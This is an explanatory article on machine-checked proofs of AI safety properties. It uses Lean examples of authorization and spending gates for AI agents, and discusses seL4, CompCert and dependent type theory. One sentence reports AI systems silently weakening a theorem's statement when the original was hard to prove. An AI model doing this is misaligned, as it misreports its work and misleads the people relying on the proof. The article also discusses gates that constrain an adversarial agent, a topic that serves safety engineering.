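# Machine-checked proofs of AI safety properties written with the help of AI

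## What a machine-checked proof of a safety property is

A machine-checked proof of a safety property is a mathematical argument that a system always meets a stated requirement, written in enough detail for a computer program to check every step. The requirement might be that an operating system never lets one program write into another's memory, or that an AI agent never makes a payment its owner has forbidden. For decades specialists wrote these proofs by hand, so slowly that only a few systems had one. AI systems can now write them, sometimes millions of lines at a time, which raises the question of how much of AI safety people could establish this way.

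### Testing some inputs, proving a statement about all of them

People usually check whether a program works by running it on many inputs. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers on every possible pair. There are $2^{54}$ pairs, so at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, the test would take more than 10,000 years. Any practical test therefore covers a tiny fraction of the cases and can miss a whole class of difficult ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. His solution was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

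Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, have a small example of such reasoning. A program has to combine a list of decisions, each "allow" or "deny", into one verdict, and a single "deny" anywhere in the list is supposed to settle the matter. The function `authorize` reads the list from the front:

- If the list is empty, the verdict is deny.
- If the first entry is deny, the verdict is deny.
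- If the first entry is allow, drop it and apply the same rules to the rest.

The theorem is that `authorize (pre ++ [deny] ++ suf) = deny` for all lists `pre` and `suf`, where `++` joins lists. There are infinitely many such lists, so no test run could cover them all. If `pre` is empty, the combined list begins with deny and the function returns deny. If the theorem holds for some `pre`, it also holds when one more entry is added to the front. If that entry is deny, the function returns deny. If it is allow, the function drops it and continues with the list for which the theorem already holds. Every list can be built from the empty one by adding entries to the front, so the theorem holds for every `pre`.

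It is also less reassuring than it looks, because the function refuses everything. Given a list containing only "allow", the function drops the entries one by one, reaches the empty list and returns deny. Trying to prove a second theorem, that a non-empty list of only "allow" entries returns allow, would have exposed the problem, because that theorem is false. The first theorem is still true and its proof is correct. Leroy notes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that a compiler that rejects every program likewise satisfies the correctness theorem but is useless.

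### From a requirement to a running system

A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks definitions, theorems and proofs that people or AI systems write in its formal language. The main ones are Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Isabelle. The specification is the formal statement of what a system must or must not do; in the example, it is the equation about all lists. The formal model is the mathematical description of the program, machine or environment that the theorem is about; in the example, it is the three-rule function. A proof is a chain of steps from the definitions to the theorem, each following a fixed rule of logic.

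Inside the proof assistant, a small component called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) accepts or rejects the proof. Lean's standard kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++. The trusted base is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for the conclusion to hold of the real system.

These pieces connect as follows.

| Link | Who or what vouches for it |
|---|---|
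| Requirement in words → specification | A person. No program has access to what people meant. |
| Real system → formal model | A person, sometimes with a translation tool or with tests that compare the two. |
| Specification and model → proof | Nobody has to. A person or an AI system may write it. |
| Proof → check | A machine, namely the kernel. |
| Checked theorem → deployed system | People, who have to see to it that the hardware, the settings and the surrounding code match the proof's assumptions. |

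The machine checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, while people have to check that the statement captures the intended property and that the model matches the running system. Cedar, an authorization language from Amazon Web Services, has a Lean model, much like the toy function, alongside production code in the programming language Rust. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, about 100 million random tests a night compare the two. The theorems are about the Lean model, and testing connects them to the running code, so "Cedar is proved correct" would be imprecise. The division of labour is still sensible, and by Freer and Subramanian's account, the Lean work has found four bugs that testing missed.

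### Four kinds of property

The properties that matter for AI safety fall into four kinds, and the weak link is in a different place in each.

- Properties of the ordinary software that AI systems run on, such as operating systems, compilers and cryptographic libraries. An example is that a program confined to one compartment cannot alter data in another. Program code has a meaning that one can write down nearly exactly, so the formal model can be close to the real thing.
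- Properties of the rules that limit an agent's actions: which files it may open, which tools it may call, how much it may spend. The allow/deny theorem is a miniature of these. The proof concerns the gatekeeper and not the AI behind it, so it holds however the AI behaves, provided that every action really does pass through the gatekeeper.
- Properties of a neural network's outputs, for instance that no tiny change to a picture of a stop sign changes the label. A trained network is already a mathematical function with known numbers in it, so the formal model comes almost free. The function is enormous, though, and for a chatbot the specification is missing, because there is no agreed formula for "a harmful reply".
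- Properties of a whole AI system in the world, such as that its deployment does not lead to a catastrophe. Here the formal model would have to include people, institutions and physics, which is what the research programme known as guaranteed safe AI proposes to attempt.

### What proofs cost by hand

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved in Isabelle that its C code behaves exactly as an abstract specification describes. They did this in two stages, through an intermediate description that contained the design details. At each stage they showed that the lower layer does nothing the upper one forbids. Their model of the programs running on top allows any behaviour at all, including malicious behaviour, which is the feature one would want if the program on top were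 an untrusted AI agent. It follows from the theorem that the microkernel never crashes and never enters an infinite loop, as long as the assumptions hold.

The seL4 microkernel had 8,700 lines of C and took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, 11 on seL4 itself and 9 on tools and libraries. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, gives a figure of 25 person-years, which includes the design and the code, and notes that the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines. Klein and colleagues expected the proof of a second, similar microkernel to take only 6 person-years. Changes to the kernel required further proof work. One simple system call took a day to build and less than a week to prove, but changes to interrupts, page tables and address spaces took 1.5 to 2 person-years to re-verify.

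Student projects and a port to another processor found 16 defects in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144. Many were typos, and many of those could still have crashed the system or opened a security hole. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. It also reports that defects appeared over the same period in every class of unverified code around it, such as the boot code. This is the project's own count, but its willingness to report defects in the unverified code makes its claim about the verified code easier to believe.

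CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into a processor's instructions, and Leroy both wrote and verified most of it in Rocq. The theorem is

$$\forall S, C, B \notin \mathrm{Wrong}:\quad \mathrm{Comp}(S) = \mathrm{OK}(C) \,\wedge\, S \Downarrow B \;\Rightarrow\; C \Downarrow B$$

This means that if the compiler turns source program $S$ into code $C$, and $S$ has an observable behaviour $B$ that is not an error, then $C$ also has behaviour $B$. The development took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines. The correctness proof made up 76% of those lines, and the compiler's own algorithms 14%. By 2018 the development had grown to roughly 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, according to Portland State University's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

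Both projects publish their trusted base. For seL4, *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of boot code, the hardware, and any device that can write to memory directly. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing, so it does not rule out a program that leaks them through how long it takes to run. For CompCert, Leroy lists the formal definitions of the two languages, the unverified parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turn the Rocq text into a runnable program, and Rocq itself. Leroy thinks Rocq is probably the least worrying of these and the language definitions are the most delicate, because someone has to judge whether they match what C programmers and chip makers mean.

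Few people paid for proofs this expensive. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, converts the seL4 figures into 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code, and makes a self-described wild guess that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. For most systems, the expected cost of the bugs was lower than the cost of proving them absent, and users bore most of the cost of the bugs. In May 2026, Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, still described verified code as too expensive for all but rare use in production.

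### Finding a proof and checking one

Nearly all of that work went into finding the proofs. Checking them takes little work. Finding a proof is harder in principle, because Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists. A search for a proof therefore has no guarantee of success, while a checker only has to go through the finished proof and confirm that each step matches a rule. In Lean and Rocq, the checker goes through the proof term, a complete low-level record of the proof, and the result doesn't depend on who or what produced it.

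The checker makes it unnecessary to trust the prover. Leroy describes an older scheme that works the same way, proof-carrying code, in which a stranger sends you a program with a proof that it is safe. You run the checker and can ignore the stranger's reputation. The same argument applies when the proof comes from a language model. Kleppmann calls proof-writing one of the best uses for such models, because if the model makes up a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. He also thinks it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker. That is slightly overstated, since Lean (2026) had to fix a kernel error in July that allowed a malicious program to get any theorem accepted. Still, it is far easier to get a few thousand lines of checker code right than to vouch for everything a language model writes.

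Some verification tools lack this division. An automated solver such as Z3 takes a formula from a restricted class and automatically works out whether anything satisfies it. That saves labour, but a user who accepts the answer without checking it is trusting the whole search program. The seL4 project uses Z3 to link its C code to the binary code and rates the assurance this gives below that of Isabelle. A model checker also works automatically, visiting every state that a formal model can reach, so the states must be few enough to visit. Proof assistants have neither restriction, but somebody has to find the proof, and AI has greatly reduced the work this takes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that an AI agent wrote in about four days, while a comparable proof had taken several months by hand.

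In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared full confidence in it the next day. It helped that mathematicians had agreed since 1859 on what the Riemann hypothesis is, whereas someone has to write a new specification for a safety property. AI systems have been known to weaken a theorem's statement without saying so when the original was hard to prove. The kernel will also accept a proof of the weaker theorem, so a person still has to read the statement, even if nobody reads the proof.

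## How dependent types state and prove a property

In Lean and Rocq, the statement a person has to read is written in dependent type theory, the same language as the programs and proofs. Isabelle's logic is simpler and has no types that depend on values.

In an ordinary programming language, a type describes a kind of data. `3 : Nat` means that 3 is a natural number, and `Nat → Nat` is the type of functions that take a natural number and return one. Such types can't express much. *Formally verifying Erlang/Elixir programs with embedded Lean proofs* (Valim, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function, which in most languages would have the type `List[Int] -> List[Int]`. A function that ignores its input and returns the empty list has that type too. A dependent type can rule that function out because, unlike an ordinary type, it can refer to the particular list that went in.

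### Propositions as types

Dependently typed languages treat a statement as a type whose members are its proofs. The type has a member if the statement is true and is empty otherwise. To prove a statement `P`, you write a term `t`, and the type checker confirms that `t : P` the same way it confirms that `3 : Nat`. The same type checker can therefore check both programs and proofs.

Take implication. The type `P → Q` contains the functions that turn any proof of `P` into a proof of `Q`. If you have such a function and a proof of `P`, you can apply one to the other and get a proof of `Q`, which is what "P implies Q" ought to let you do. Lean's tutorial begins with an example much like this one:

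```lean
theorem t1 (p q : Prop) : p → q → p := fun hp hq => hp
```

`Prop` is the type of statements. The part between the colon and `:=` is the theorem: if `p`, then if `q`, then `p`. The part after `:=` is the proof, a function that takes a proof `hp` of `p` and a proof `hq` of `q` and returns `hp`.

The other logical connectives work similarly.

| Statement | What counts as a proof |
|---|---|
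| P and Q | A pair: a proof of P and a proof of Q |
| P or Q | A proof of either one, with a tag for which |
| P implies Q | A function from proofs of P to proofs of Q |
| Not P | A function from proofs of P to proofs of `False`, a type with no members |
| For all x, P(x) | A function that takes any x and returns a proof of P(x) |
| There exists an x with P(x) | A pair: a particular x and a proof of P(x) for that x |

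A "for all" statement requires a dependent type. A function that proves P(x) for all x must return a proof of P(3) when given 3 and a proof of P(4) when given 4. P(3) and P(4) are different types, so the type of the output depends on the value of the input. Lean writes this dependent function type as `(x : A) → P x` or `∀ x : A, P x`. Freer and Subramanian explain that ordinary functions and implications are both special cases of it.

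Their example of "there exists" is the statement that 3 is odd, which they define as `∃ k, 3 = 2 * k + 1`. The proof is `⟨1, by decide⟩`, which pairs the number 1 with a proof, found by computation, that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.

Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. *Type Theory*, a set of lecture slides, describes two consequences. First, a program can't behave differently depending on which proof it receives, so the compiler can delete proofs before the program runs. Second, a program can't extract the number from a proof of "there exists". A programmer who needs the number uses a subtype instead, such as `{ k : Nat // 3 = 2 * k + 1 }`. Its members are also pairs of a number and a proof, but the compiled program keeps the number and drops only the proof.

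### Inductive types, and induction as recursion

An inductive type is a type that someone defines by listing the ways to make its members. Lean's *Inductive Types* defines lists in essentially this way:

```lean
inductive List (α : Type) where
  | nil  : List α
  | cons : α → List α → List α
```

A list with entries of type `α` is either empty (`nil`, also written `[]`) or a first entry followed by a shorter list (`cons`, also written `r :: rs`). The natural numbers have the same structure because each is either 0 or one more than another natural number. There is no other way to make a list or a natural number, so a function that covers both cases covers every input. In the second case, the function may call itself on the shorter list or smaller number.

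For every inductive type, Lean generates a function called the recursor, which packages this up. For the natural numbers, its type amounts to

$$P(0) \;\to\; \bigl(\forall m,\; P(m) \to P(m+1)\bigr) \;\to\; \forall n,\; P(n)$$

*Notes on Lean* uses the recursor for the natural numbers to prove the axiom of induction. The recursor takes a proof of P(0) and a function that turns a proof of P(m) into a proof of P(m+1), and it returns a proof of P(n) for every n. To prove P(3), it starts from the proof of P(0) and applies the function three times. So a proof by induction is a recursive program that outputs proofs, and the induction hypothesis is the proof that the recursive call returns. If P(n) is a type of data instead of a statement, the same recursor defines an ordinary recursive function.

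The recursion has to end. Otherwise, as explained in Lean's reference manual, one could prove P by appealing to P. This is one reason proof assistants restrict definitions.

### Types with a guarantee built in

Because types can mention values, a programmer can put a requirement into the type of the data. Each member of `Fin n` is a natural number with a proof that it is below `n`. A function that looks up an entry in a list `xs` can require an index of type `Fin xs.length`, so no caller can request an entry that doesn't exist. `Vector α n` is the type of lists with exactly `n` entries, and appending a `Vector α n` to a `Vector α m` gives a `Vector α (m + n)`. *Type Theory* gives the example of matrix multiplication with the type `Mat m n -> Mat n p -> Mat m p`, which makes the compiler reject matrices with incompatible dimensions.

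A function can even compute a type. The example in Lean's manual, slightly simplified here, takes a length and returns the type of lists of that length:

```lean
def LengthList (A : Type) (len : Nat) : Type :=
  match len with
  | 0     => Unit
  | m + 1 => A × LengthList A m
```

`Unit` is a type with a single member, `()`, and `×` forms pair types. `LengthList String 2` therefore computes to `String × String × Unit`, and Lean accepts `("Hello", "there", ())` as a member. It rejects `("Wrong", "number", ())` as a member of `LengthList String 5` because what follows the two strings must have type `LengthList String 3`, and `()` does not.

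### Equality by computing and equality by proof

To accept the first of those lists, the checker had to check by computation that `LengthList String 2` and the nested pair type are the same. It replaced the name `LengthList` with its definition, substituted the arguments and followed the rule that matched. Two expressions that come out the same in this way are definitionally equal, and the user doesn't have to supply anything. The proof of `2 + 2 = 4` in Lean is just `rfl`, which proves statements of the form `a = a`. It works here because both sides compute to 4.

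Many true equalities are out of reach of this method. Lean's programming textbook uses a version of addition that goes by cases on its left argument:

```lean
def plusL : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,     k => k
  | n + 1, k => plusL n k + 1
```

The checker can reduce `plusL 0 k` to `k` without knowing what `k` is, because the first rule applies. It can't reduce `plusL k 0`, because the choice of rule depends on `k`. Even so, `plusL k 0` equals `k` for every `k`, but a person or an AI system has to state this as a theorem and prove it by induction. This is called propositional equality. *Equality* quotes Bhavik Mehta's summary that definitionally equal things "are the same" and propositionally equal things "turn out to be the same".

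Lean's designers could have made the checker recognize more types as equal, but according to Lean's manual, they limited it to keep the algorithm fast and understandable. The limit makes some true properties awkward to state. For example, joining three lists gives the same result whichever pair you join first. This is easy to state for plain lists, but when the lists have their lengths in their types, Lean rejects the obvious statement before anyone can try to prove it. One side has length `l₁ + (l₂ + l₃)` and the other has length `l₁ + l₂ + l₃`. These are equal by a theorem but not by computation, so the two sides have different types. Whoever writes the statement has to insert a conversion that cites the theorem, and such conversions make later proofs harder.

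### A spending gate

Suppose an AI agent can make payments, and its owner wants total spending to stay within 100. Every payment request goes through a gate. If the new total would stay within the limit, the gate adds the request to the running total, and otherwise it refuses.

```lean
def gate (total request : Nat) : Nat :=
  if total + request ≤ 100 then total + request else total

def run (total : Nat) : List Nat → Nat
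  | []      => total
  | r :: rs => run (gate total r) rs
```

The first line declares a function that takes the current total and a request, both natural numbers, and returns the new total. The second line gives the rule. `run` handles a list of requests. If no requests are left, it returns the current total. Otherwise it passes the first request `r` to the gate and continues with the remaining requests `rs` and the new total.

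Starting from 0, requests of 30, 50 and 40 leave totals of 30, 80 and 80. The gate rejects the third request because it would raise the total to 120.

The proof has two parts. The first is about a single request:

```lean
theorem gate_le (t r : Nat) (h : t ≤ 100) : gate t r ≤ 100 := by
  unfold gate
  split
  · assumption
  · assumption
```

- The first line is the statement. For any total `t` and request `r`, given a proof `h` that `t` is at most 100, the new total is at most 100. The word `by` introduces tactics, which are commands that build the proof term.
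- `unfold gate` replaces the name with its definition, so the goal now contains the `if`.
- `split` divides the goal into two, one for each branch of the `if`.
- In the first branch the gate has accepted, so the new total is `t + r`. The condition of the `if` is precisely that `t + r ≤ 100`, and `assumption` finds it among the known facts.
- In the second branch the gate has refused, so the total is still `t`, and `assumption` finds `h`.

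The second part extends this to any list of requests:

```lean
theorem run_le : ∀ (rs : List Nat) (t : Nat), t ≤ 100 → run t rs ≤ 100
  | [],      _, h => h
  | r :: rs, t, h => run_le rs (gate t r) (gate_le t r h)
```

- The statement is a dependent function type. A proof of it takes a list `rs`, a starting total `t` and a proof that `t ≤ 100`, and returns a proof that the final total is at most 100.
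- If the list is empty, the final total is the starting total. `run t []` computes to `t`, so `h` is already the required proof.
- If the list begins with `r`, the theorem calls itself on the shorter list `rs`. The new starting total is `gate t r`, and `gate_le t r h` proves that this is at most 100. The call to itself is the induction hypothesis.

The theorem covers every starting total up to 100, although the owner only cares about starting from 0. An inductive proof for 0 alone would fail, because the total may be 30 after the first request and the induction hypothesis would only cover a total of 0. People and AI systems often have to prove something stronger than they wanted to make an induction work.

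Written directly with the recursor for lists, the proof term is:

```lean
fun rs => List.rec
  (motive := fun rs => ∀ t, t ≤ 100 → run t rs ≤ 100)
  (fun t h => h)
  (fun r rs ih t h => ih (gate t r) (gate_le t r h))
  rs
```

The `motive` is the property to prove of each list. The next two lines are the proof for the empty list and the step from `rs` to `r :: rs`, where `ih` is the induction hypothesis. The tactics are gone, apart from the reference to `gate_le`, which has a proof term of its own. For the requests 30, 50 and 40, with `h₀` a proof that 0 ≤ 100, this term computes to

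```lean
gate_le 80 40 (gate_le 30 50 (gate_le 0 30 h₀))
```

Read from the inside out, this shows that the total is within the limit after the 30, then the 50, then the refused 40. The general proof describes how to build such a chain for any list.

The theorem holds for every list of requests, wherever the requests come from. It covers even an agent that watches which requests the gate refuses and chooses the next one accordingly, because the requests it has sent at any point form a list.

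### The same gate in 8-bit arithmetic

Now suppose the programmer stores each amount in a single byte, as an 8-bit unsigned integer from 0 to 255. Lean's type for these integers is `UInt8`. Lean's *Init.Data.UInt.Basic* specifies that `UInt8` addition wraps around on overflow, so 255 + 1 gives 0.

```lean
def gate8 (total request : UInt8) : UInt8 :=
  if total + request ≤ 100 then total + request else total
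```

Only the types and the name have changed. With a total of 80 and a request of 200, the true sum is 280, but 8-bit arithmetic gives 280 − 256 = 24. Since 24 is at most 100, the gate accepts the request. The agent has now spent 280, but the recorded total is 24, which leaves room for another 76.

Tests could easily miss this. When the total is 80, the gate rightly refuses every request from 21 to 175 but wrongly accepts every request from 176 to 255. A tester who tried 40, 100 and 150 would see three correct refusals.

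The theorem `run_le` is still true. It is about `run`, which uses `gate`, and `gate` adds natural numbers, which have no upper limit in Lean. There, 80 + 200 is 280 and the gate refuses. `gate8` does not occur in the theorem, so no behaviour of `gate8` could make it false. It would be a mistake, though, to present `run_le` as a theorem about the 8-bit program. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, distinguishes the language a proof is about from the language the proof is written in. An expression such as `1+1` can occur in both and mean different things. Similarly, both gates contain `total + request`, but `+` is a different operation in each.

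Proving the theorem again for `gate8` would not reveal the bug. The same proof works, because the stored total never exceeds 100. It is 24 after the bad payment, but it no longer equals the money spent. In the version with natural numbers, a total that starts at 0 always equals the sum of the accepted requests, so limiting the total also limits spending, and the theorem did not have to state the connection. A better specification would be that the sum of the accepted requests, counted in natural numbers, never exceeds 100. That statement is false of `gate8`, so trying to prove it would expose the bug.

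One repair is to test `request ≤ 100 - total` instead. As long as the total is at most 100, the subtraction cannot go below 0, and at a total of 80 the gate refuses anything over 20. One can then prove that the repaired gate always gives the same number as `gate`, so `run_le` applies to the 8-bit program too. Another repair is to add in natural numbers and then convert the result to 8 bits. Lean's library has three ways to convert. One wraps around, another returns 255 for anything too large, and the third requires a proof that the number is below 256. With the third, a programmer who forgets about overflow gets a type error instead of a payment of 200.

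### A separate theorem or a richer type

`gate` is an ordinary function, and the theorems about it are separate. The alternative is to build the limit into the type of the total:

```lean
structure Total where
  val : Nat
  ok  : val ≤ 100

def safeGate (t : Total) (r : Nat) : Total :=
  if fits : t.val + r ≤ 100 then ⟨t.val + r, fits⟩ else t
```

A `Total` is a number `val` together with a proof `ok` that it is at most 100. The `if` gives the name `fits` to the proof that its condition holds. If `safeGate` accepts a request, it returns the new sum paired with that proof; otherwise it returns the old total, which already has one. A programmer who left out the test would have no proof to put in the pair, and the program would not compile. No one has to write an induction to cover a list of requests, because a function that passes the list through `safeGate` returns a `Total`, which includes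 the proof. The compiler erases the proofs, so the running program handles only numbers.

This is attractive, but the drawbacks grow quickly. Lean's textbook warns that each such property needs its own data type, and each data type needs its own library, because functions for plain lists don't work on lists with lengths. Functions that appear in types have to recurse in the same pattern as the programs that use them, or the code needs many equality proofs like the one for joining three lists. Complicated types can also slow down checking. If the owner later adds a daily limit, `Total` has to change, along with every function that builds a `Total`.

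A separate theorem doesn't change the program. People can prove it years later, about code that somebody else wrote, and can add more theorems without changing the first. It also suits properties that relate several uses of a function. For example, Freer and Subramanian prove that encrypting a message twice with the same one-time pad, a secret key as long as the message, gives back the original. This property involves two calls to the encryption function, so it would fit badly into the type of either. The seL4 and CompCert theorems are also separate from their programs. The disadvantage of a separate theorem is that the program compiles and runs even if nobody has proved anything about it. Anyone who uses `gate_le` also has to supply a proof that the old total was within the limit, which `safeGate` gets from its input.

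*Type Theory* recommends a combination: write the plain function, prove the theorem, then bundle the two. For the gate, this takes two lines:

```lean
def bundledGate (t : Total) (r : Nat) : Total :=
  ⟨gate t.val r, gate_le t.val r t.ok⟩
```

For small and stable requirements, such as an index that must lie within a list, the richer type is usually worth having from the start. For a property of a whole system, a separate theorem is easier to state and change. Either approach guarantees only the stated property. A gate that refuses every payment also has the type `Total → Nat → Total`, and a version of `Total` with an 8-bit `val` would let a gate accept the payment of 200 and record 24, with a valid proof that 24 is at most 100.

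## Which definitions a proof assistant allows, and why

A theorem about `Total` or `gate` depends on how those names are defined. A bad definition usually describes the wrong thing, which a careful reader can notice. But some definitions contradict themselves, and if a proof assistant accepts one, every statement becomes provable, including that `gate8` never overspends. Proof assistants therefore restrict which definitions a user may write and when the checker may replace a name with its definition. These rules are called the definitional discipline.

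### A type that proves everything

A function on an inductive type needs one case for each constructor. `False` has no constructors, so a function from `False` to any type needs no cases. *Type Theory* points out that this follows from the recursor, without any axiom. Applying such a function to a member of `False` would therefore give a proof of anything.

The following type would supply one:

```lean
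inductive Bad where
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad

theorem refute : Bad → False
  | .mk f => f (.mk f)

theorem boom : False := refute (.mk refute)
```

Lean rejects the first declaration. If it didn't, the rest would take two steps.

- `refute` shows that `Bad` has no members. Any member must have the form `mk f`, where `f` is a function from `Bad` to `False`. Applying `f` to that same member gives a member of `False`.
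- `boom` shows that `Bad` does have a member. `refute` is a function from `Bad` to `False`, which is exactly what `mk` takes, so `mk refute` is a member of `Bad`. Applying `refute` to it gives a member of `False`.

After that, `False.elim boom` proves 280 ≤ 100 or any other statement. Read as a statement, `Bad` is true if `Bad` is false, much like the sentence "this sentence is false". Neither theorem calls itself, so a rule against endless recursion would not catch the problem. Yet `boom` never finishes computing, because `refute (mk refute)` reduces to itself.

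A constructor can lead to a contradiction even if it doesn't mention `False`. In the example in Lean's manual, the constructor that does this takes a function from `Bad` to `Bad`.

### Strict positivity

The strict positivity rule excludes both versions. A constructor may take members of the type being defined, as `cons` takes a shorter list, or a function that returns such members. For example, `node : (Nat → Tree) → Tree` builds a tree with one branch for every natural number. A constructor may not take a function whose input is a member of the type being defined.

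This is because building a tree requires only trees that you have already built, while building a member of `Bad` requires a function that can already handle every member of `Bad`, including the one you are about to build.

The rule also excludes some harmless types, as Lean's manual acknowledges. One of its examples is a type `Fix f`, whose constructor takes an `f (Fix f)`. If `f` is `List`, this describes trees in which each node has a list of subtrees, and Lean accepts that type when someone declares it directly. But `f` could also be the operation that turns a type `t` into `t → t`, which would give `Fix f` the same form as `Bad`. Lean has to accept or reject `Fix` for every `f` at once, so it rejects `Fix`, and users have to declare each harmless case separately. The rule also affects people who model programming languages. It would be convenient to represent a function in the modelled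 language by a Lean function from terms to terms, but the constructor would have the same shape as the one for `Bad`.

### Recursion that has to end

A function that calls itself forever is just as dangerous. Suppose Lean accepted this:

```lean
def f (n : Nat) : Nat := f n + 1
```

Then `f 0` would equal `f 0 + 1`. No natural number equals its own successor, so `False` would follow.

Lean prevents this by translating recursive functions into recursors, which recurse only on smaller parts of their input. The kernel then checks the use of the recursor and needs no separate termination analysis. The translation serves only to show that the function terminates. Lean compiles the original recursive function in the usual way to produce the program that runs.

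The translation is automatic for `run` because each call passes on a shorter list. Division by repeated subtraction is less direct. To divide `n` by `d`, the function calls itself on `n - d`, which requires a proof that `n - d` is smaller than `n`. Lean tries to prove such facts itself. If it fails, the author has to name a quantity that shrinks with every call and prove that it does.

Some useful programs don't end, though. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language runs forever on some inputs, and a server that passes requests to an AI agent is supposed to keep going. The usual solution is to define a single step as a function and prove a theorem about any number of steps. Lean also has the keyword `partial`, which lets a function skip the termination check. Such a function runs normally, but proofs can't use its body, so nobody can prove what it computes.

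### Levels of types

`3` has type `Nat`, and `Nat` has type `Type`. `Type` also needs a type, but the simplest choice, `Type` itself, leads to Girard's paradox, a type-theoretic version of an older paradox about orderings.

The argument concerns well-orderings, orderings in which one can't keep stepping down forever. If two well-orderings differ in length, the shorter one matches an initial part of the longer one. Let W be the arrangement of all well-orderings by length. W is itself a well-ordering, and it is longer than each of its members. If there were a type of all types, W would be one of its own members and therefore longer than itself. One could then step down from W to W forever, which a well-ordering doesn't allow.

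Lean and Rocq block this by sorting types into levels called universes. In Lean, `Nat` belongs to `Type`, `Type` belongs to `Type 1`, `Type 1` belongs to `Type 2`, and so on. A type that collects things from one level belongs to a higher one, so W can't be among its own members. Rocq's *Calculus of Inductive Constructions* gives the same reason for its infinite hierarchy.

The levels matter to programmers who store types as data. Suppose each tool that an AI agent can call has its own type of input:

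```lean
structure Tool where
  Input : Type
  run   : Input → String
```

A `Tool` contains a type, so `Tool` belongs to `Type 1`, not `Type`. A tool therefore can't take another tool as input, because `Input` has to belong to `Type`. Making the level a variable lets tools at one level take tools from the level below as input, but a tool that accepts every tool, including itself, is still impossible.

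Users of Rocq usually write `Type` and let the system work out the levels. Rocq records which levels must lie below which others and reports a "universe inconsistency" if these requirements form a circle. The error can be confusing because two definitions may each be fine alone and clash only when used together.

`Prop`, the type of statements, is an exception. A statement about all types, or about all statements, stays in `Prop` instead of moving up a level. In return, Lean limits what programs can extract from proofs.

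### De Bruijn's case for weak frameworks

Levels are one way to limit what a term may quantify over. An older way is to forbid quantifying over types altogether, as the Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn did in Automath, a family of languages from the late 1960s. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) calls Automath the first working theorem prover.

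Abstraction means turning an expression that contains a variable into a function of that variable. *A Survey of the Project AUTOMATH* (de Bruijn, 1980) explains that in the two main Automath languages, the variable may range over the members of a type but not over all types. A user can still write "let A be a type", prove that reversing a list of A's twice gives back the original list, and later use the result for numbers or names. But the user can't put "for every type A" inside a larger statement, for instance as the condition of another theorem. The calculus of constructions, which Coquand and Huet devised around 1984, permits this, and Rocq and Lean descend from it.

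*A plea for weaker frameworks* (de Bruijn, 1991) separates the frame, meaning the rules built into the checker, from the books that people write in it. Other designers had been adding rules to the frame so that the checker would treat more expressions as definitionally equal. De Bruijn wanted to keep the frame weak in this respect too, by moving such rules into the books, where people would state equalities as axioms or prove them as theorems. The 1980 survey similarly argues for keeping axioms out of the foundations so that people are free to accept or reject them. A reader can refuse a book because they dislike one of its axioms, but everyone who uses the checker has to trust the rules in its frame.

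The largest test of Automath was van Benthem Jutting's translation of a German textbook that builds up the number systems from the natural numbers. Geuvers and Nederpelt count 13,433 lines, of which only 26 introduce something without defining or proving it. *A Nice and Accurate Checker for the Mathematical Language Automath* reports that the compressed translation is 3.7 times as large as the compressed original. The weak language could therefore handle a real book at a tolerable length, but checking the translation relied heavily on definitional equality. The checker replaced names by their definitions more than 20,000 times and applied functions to arguments more than 6,000 times. It used another built-in rule, that the function taking `x` to `f x` is the same as `f`, only twice, which suggests that some built-in rules are hardly needed.

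More recent evidence comes from Isabelle, whose usual logic, higher-order logic, has no dependent types. *Why don't you use dependent types?* (Paulson, 2025) describes a project to formalize advanced mathematics in that logic. Paulson, who created Isabelle, expected to reach material that the logic couldn't handle, and some colleagues were sure of it. The team formalized Grothendieck schemes, a central and very abstract notion of modern geometry, and Paulson recalls only a couple of proofs that needed stronger axioms. According to Paulson, critics then switched from arguing that mathematics required dependent types to arguing that dependent types made proofs nicer.

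The project shows that people can formalize much more in a restricted logic than its critics expected, although Paulson is hardly neutral and Lean's users have also formalized a vast amount of mathematics quickly. The seL4 proof, which is in Isabelle, had already shown this for safety properties of software. The main drawback of the restriction is inconvenience. For example, higher-order logic has no direct counterpart to `Vector α n`, so its users have to encode the length or state it in a separate theorem.

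### Hiding what a definition contains

Programmers also use "abstraction" to mean hiding how something works behind an interface. Proof assistants restrict this kind of abstraction too, by controlling when the checker may unfold a definition.

Lean's checker can unfold a `def`, as it did with `LengthList`, but it checks the proof of a `theorem` once and never unfolds it afterwards. This loses very little, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal.

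For functions the choice is harder. If later proofs can see the inside of `gate`, they may depend on details that its author never meant to promise, and a small change to `gate` can break them. Unfolding can also produce enormous expressions and slow the checker down. An author can avoid both problems by sealing the definition:

```lean
opaque sealedGate :
    { g : Nat → Nat → Nat // ∀ t r, t ≤ 100 → g t r ≤ 100 } :=
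  ⟨gate, gate_le⟩
```

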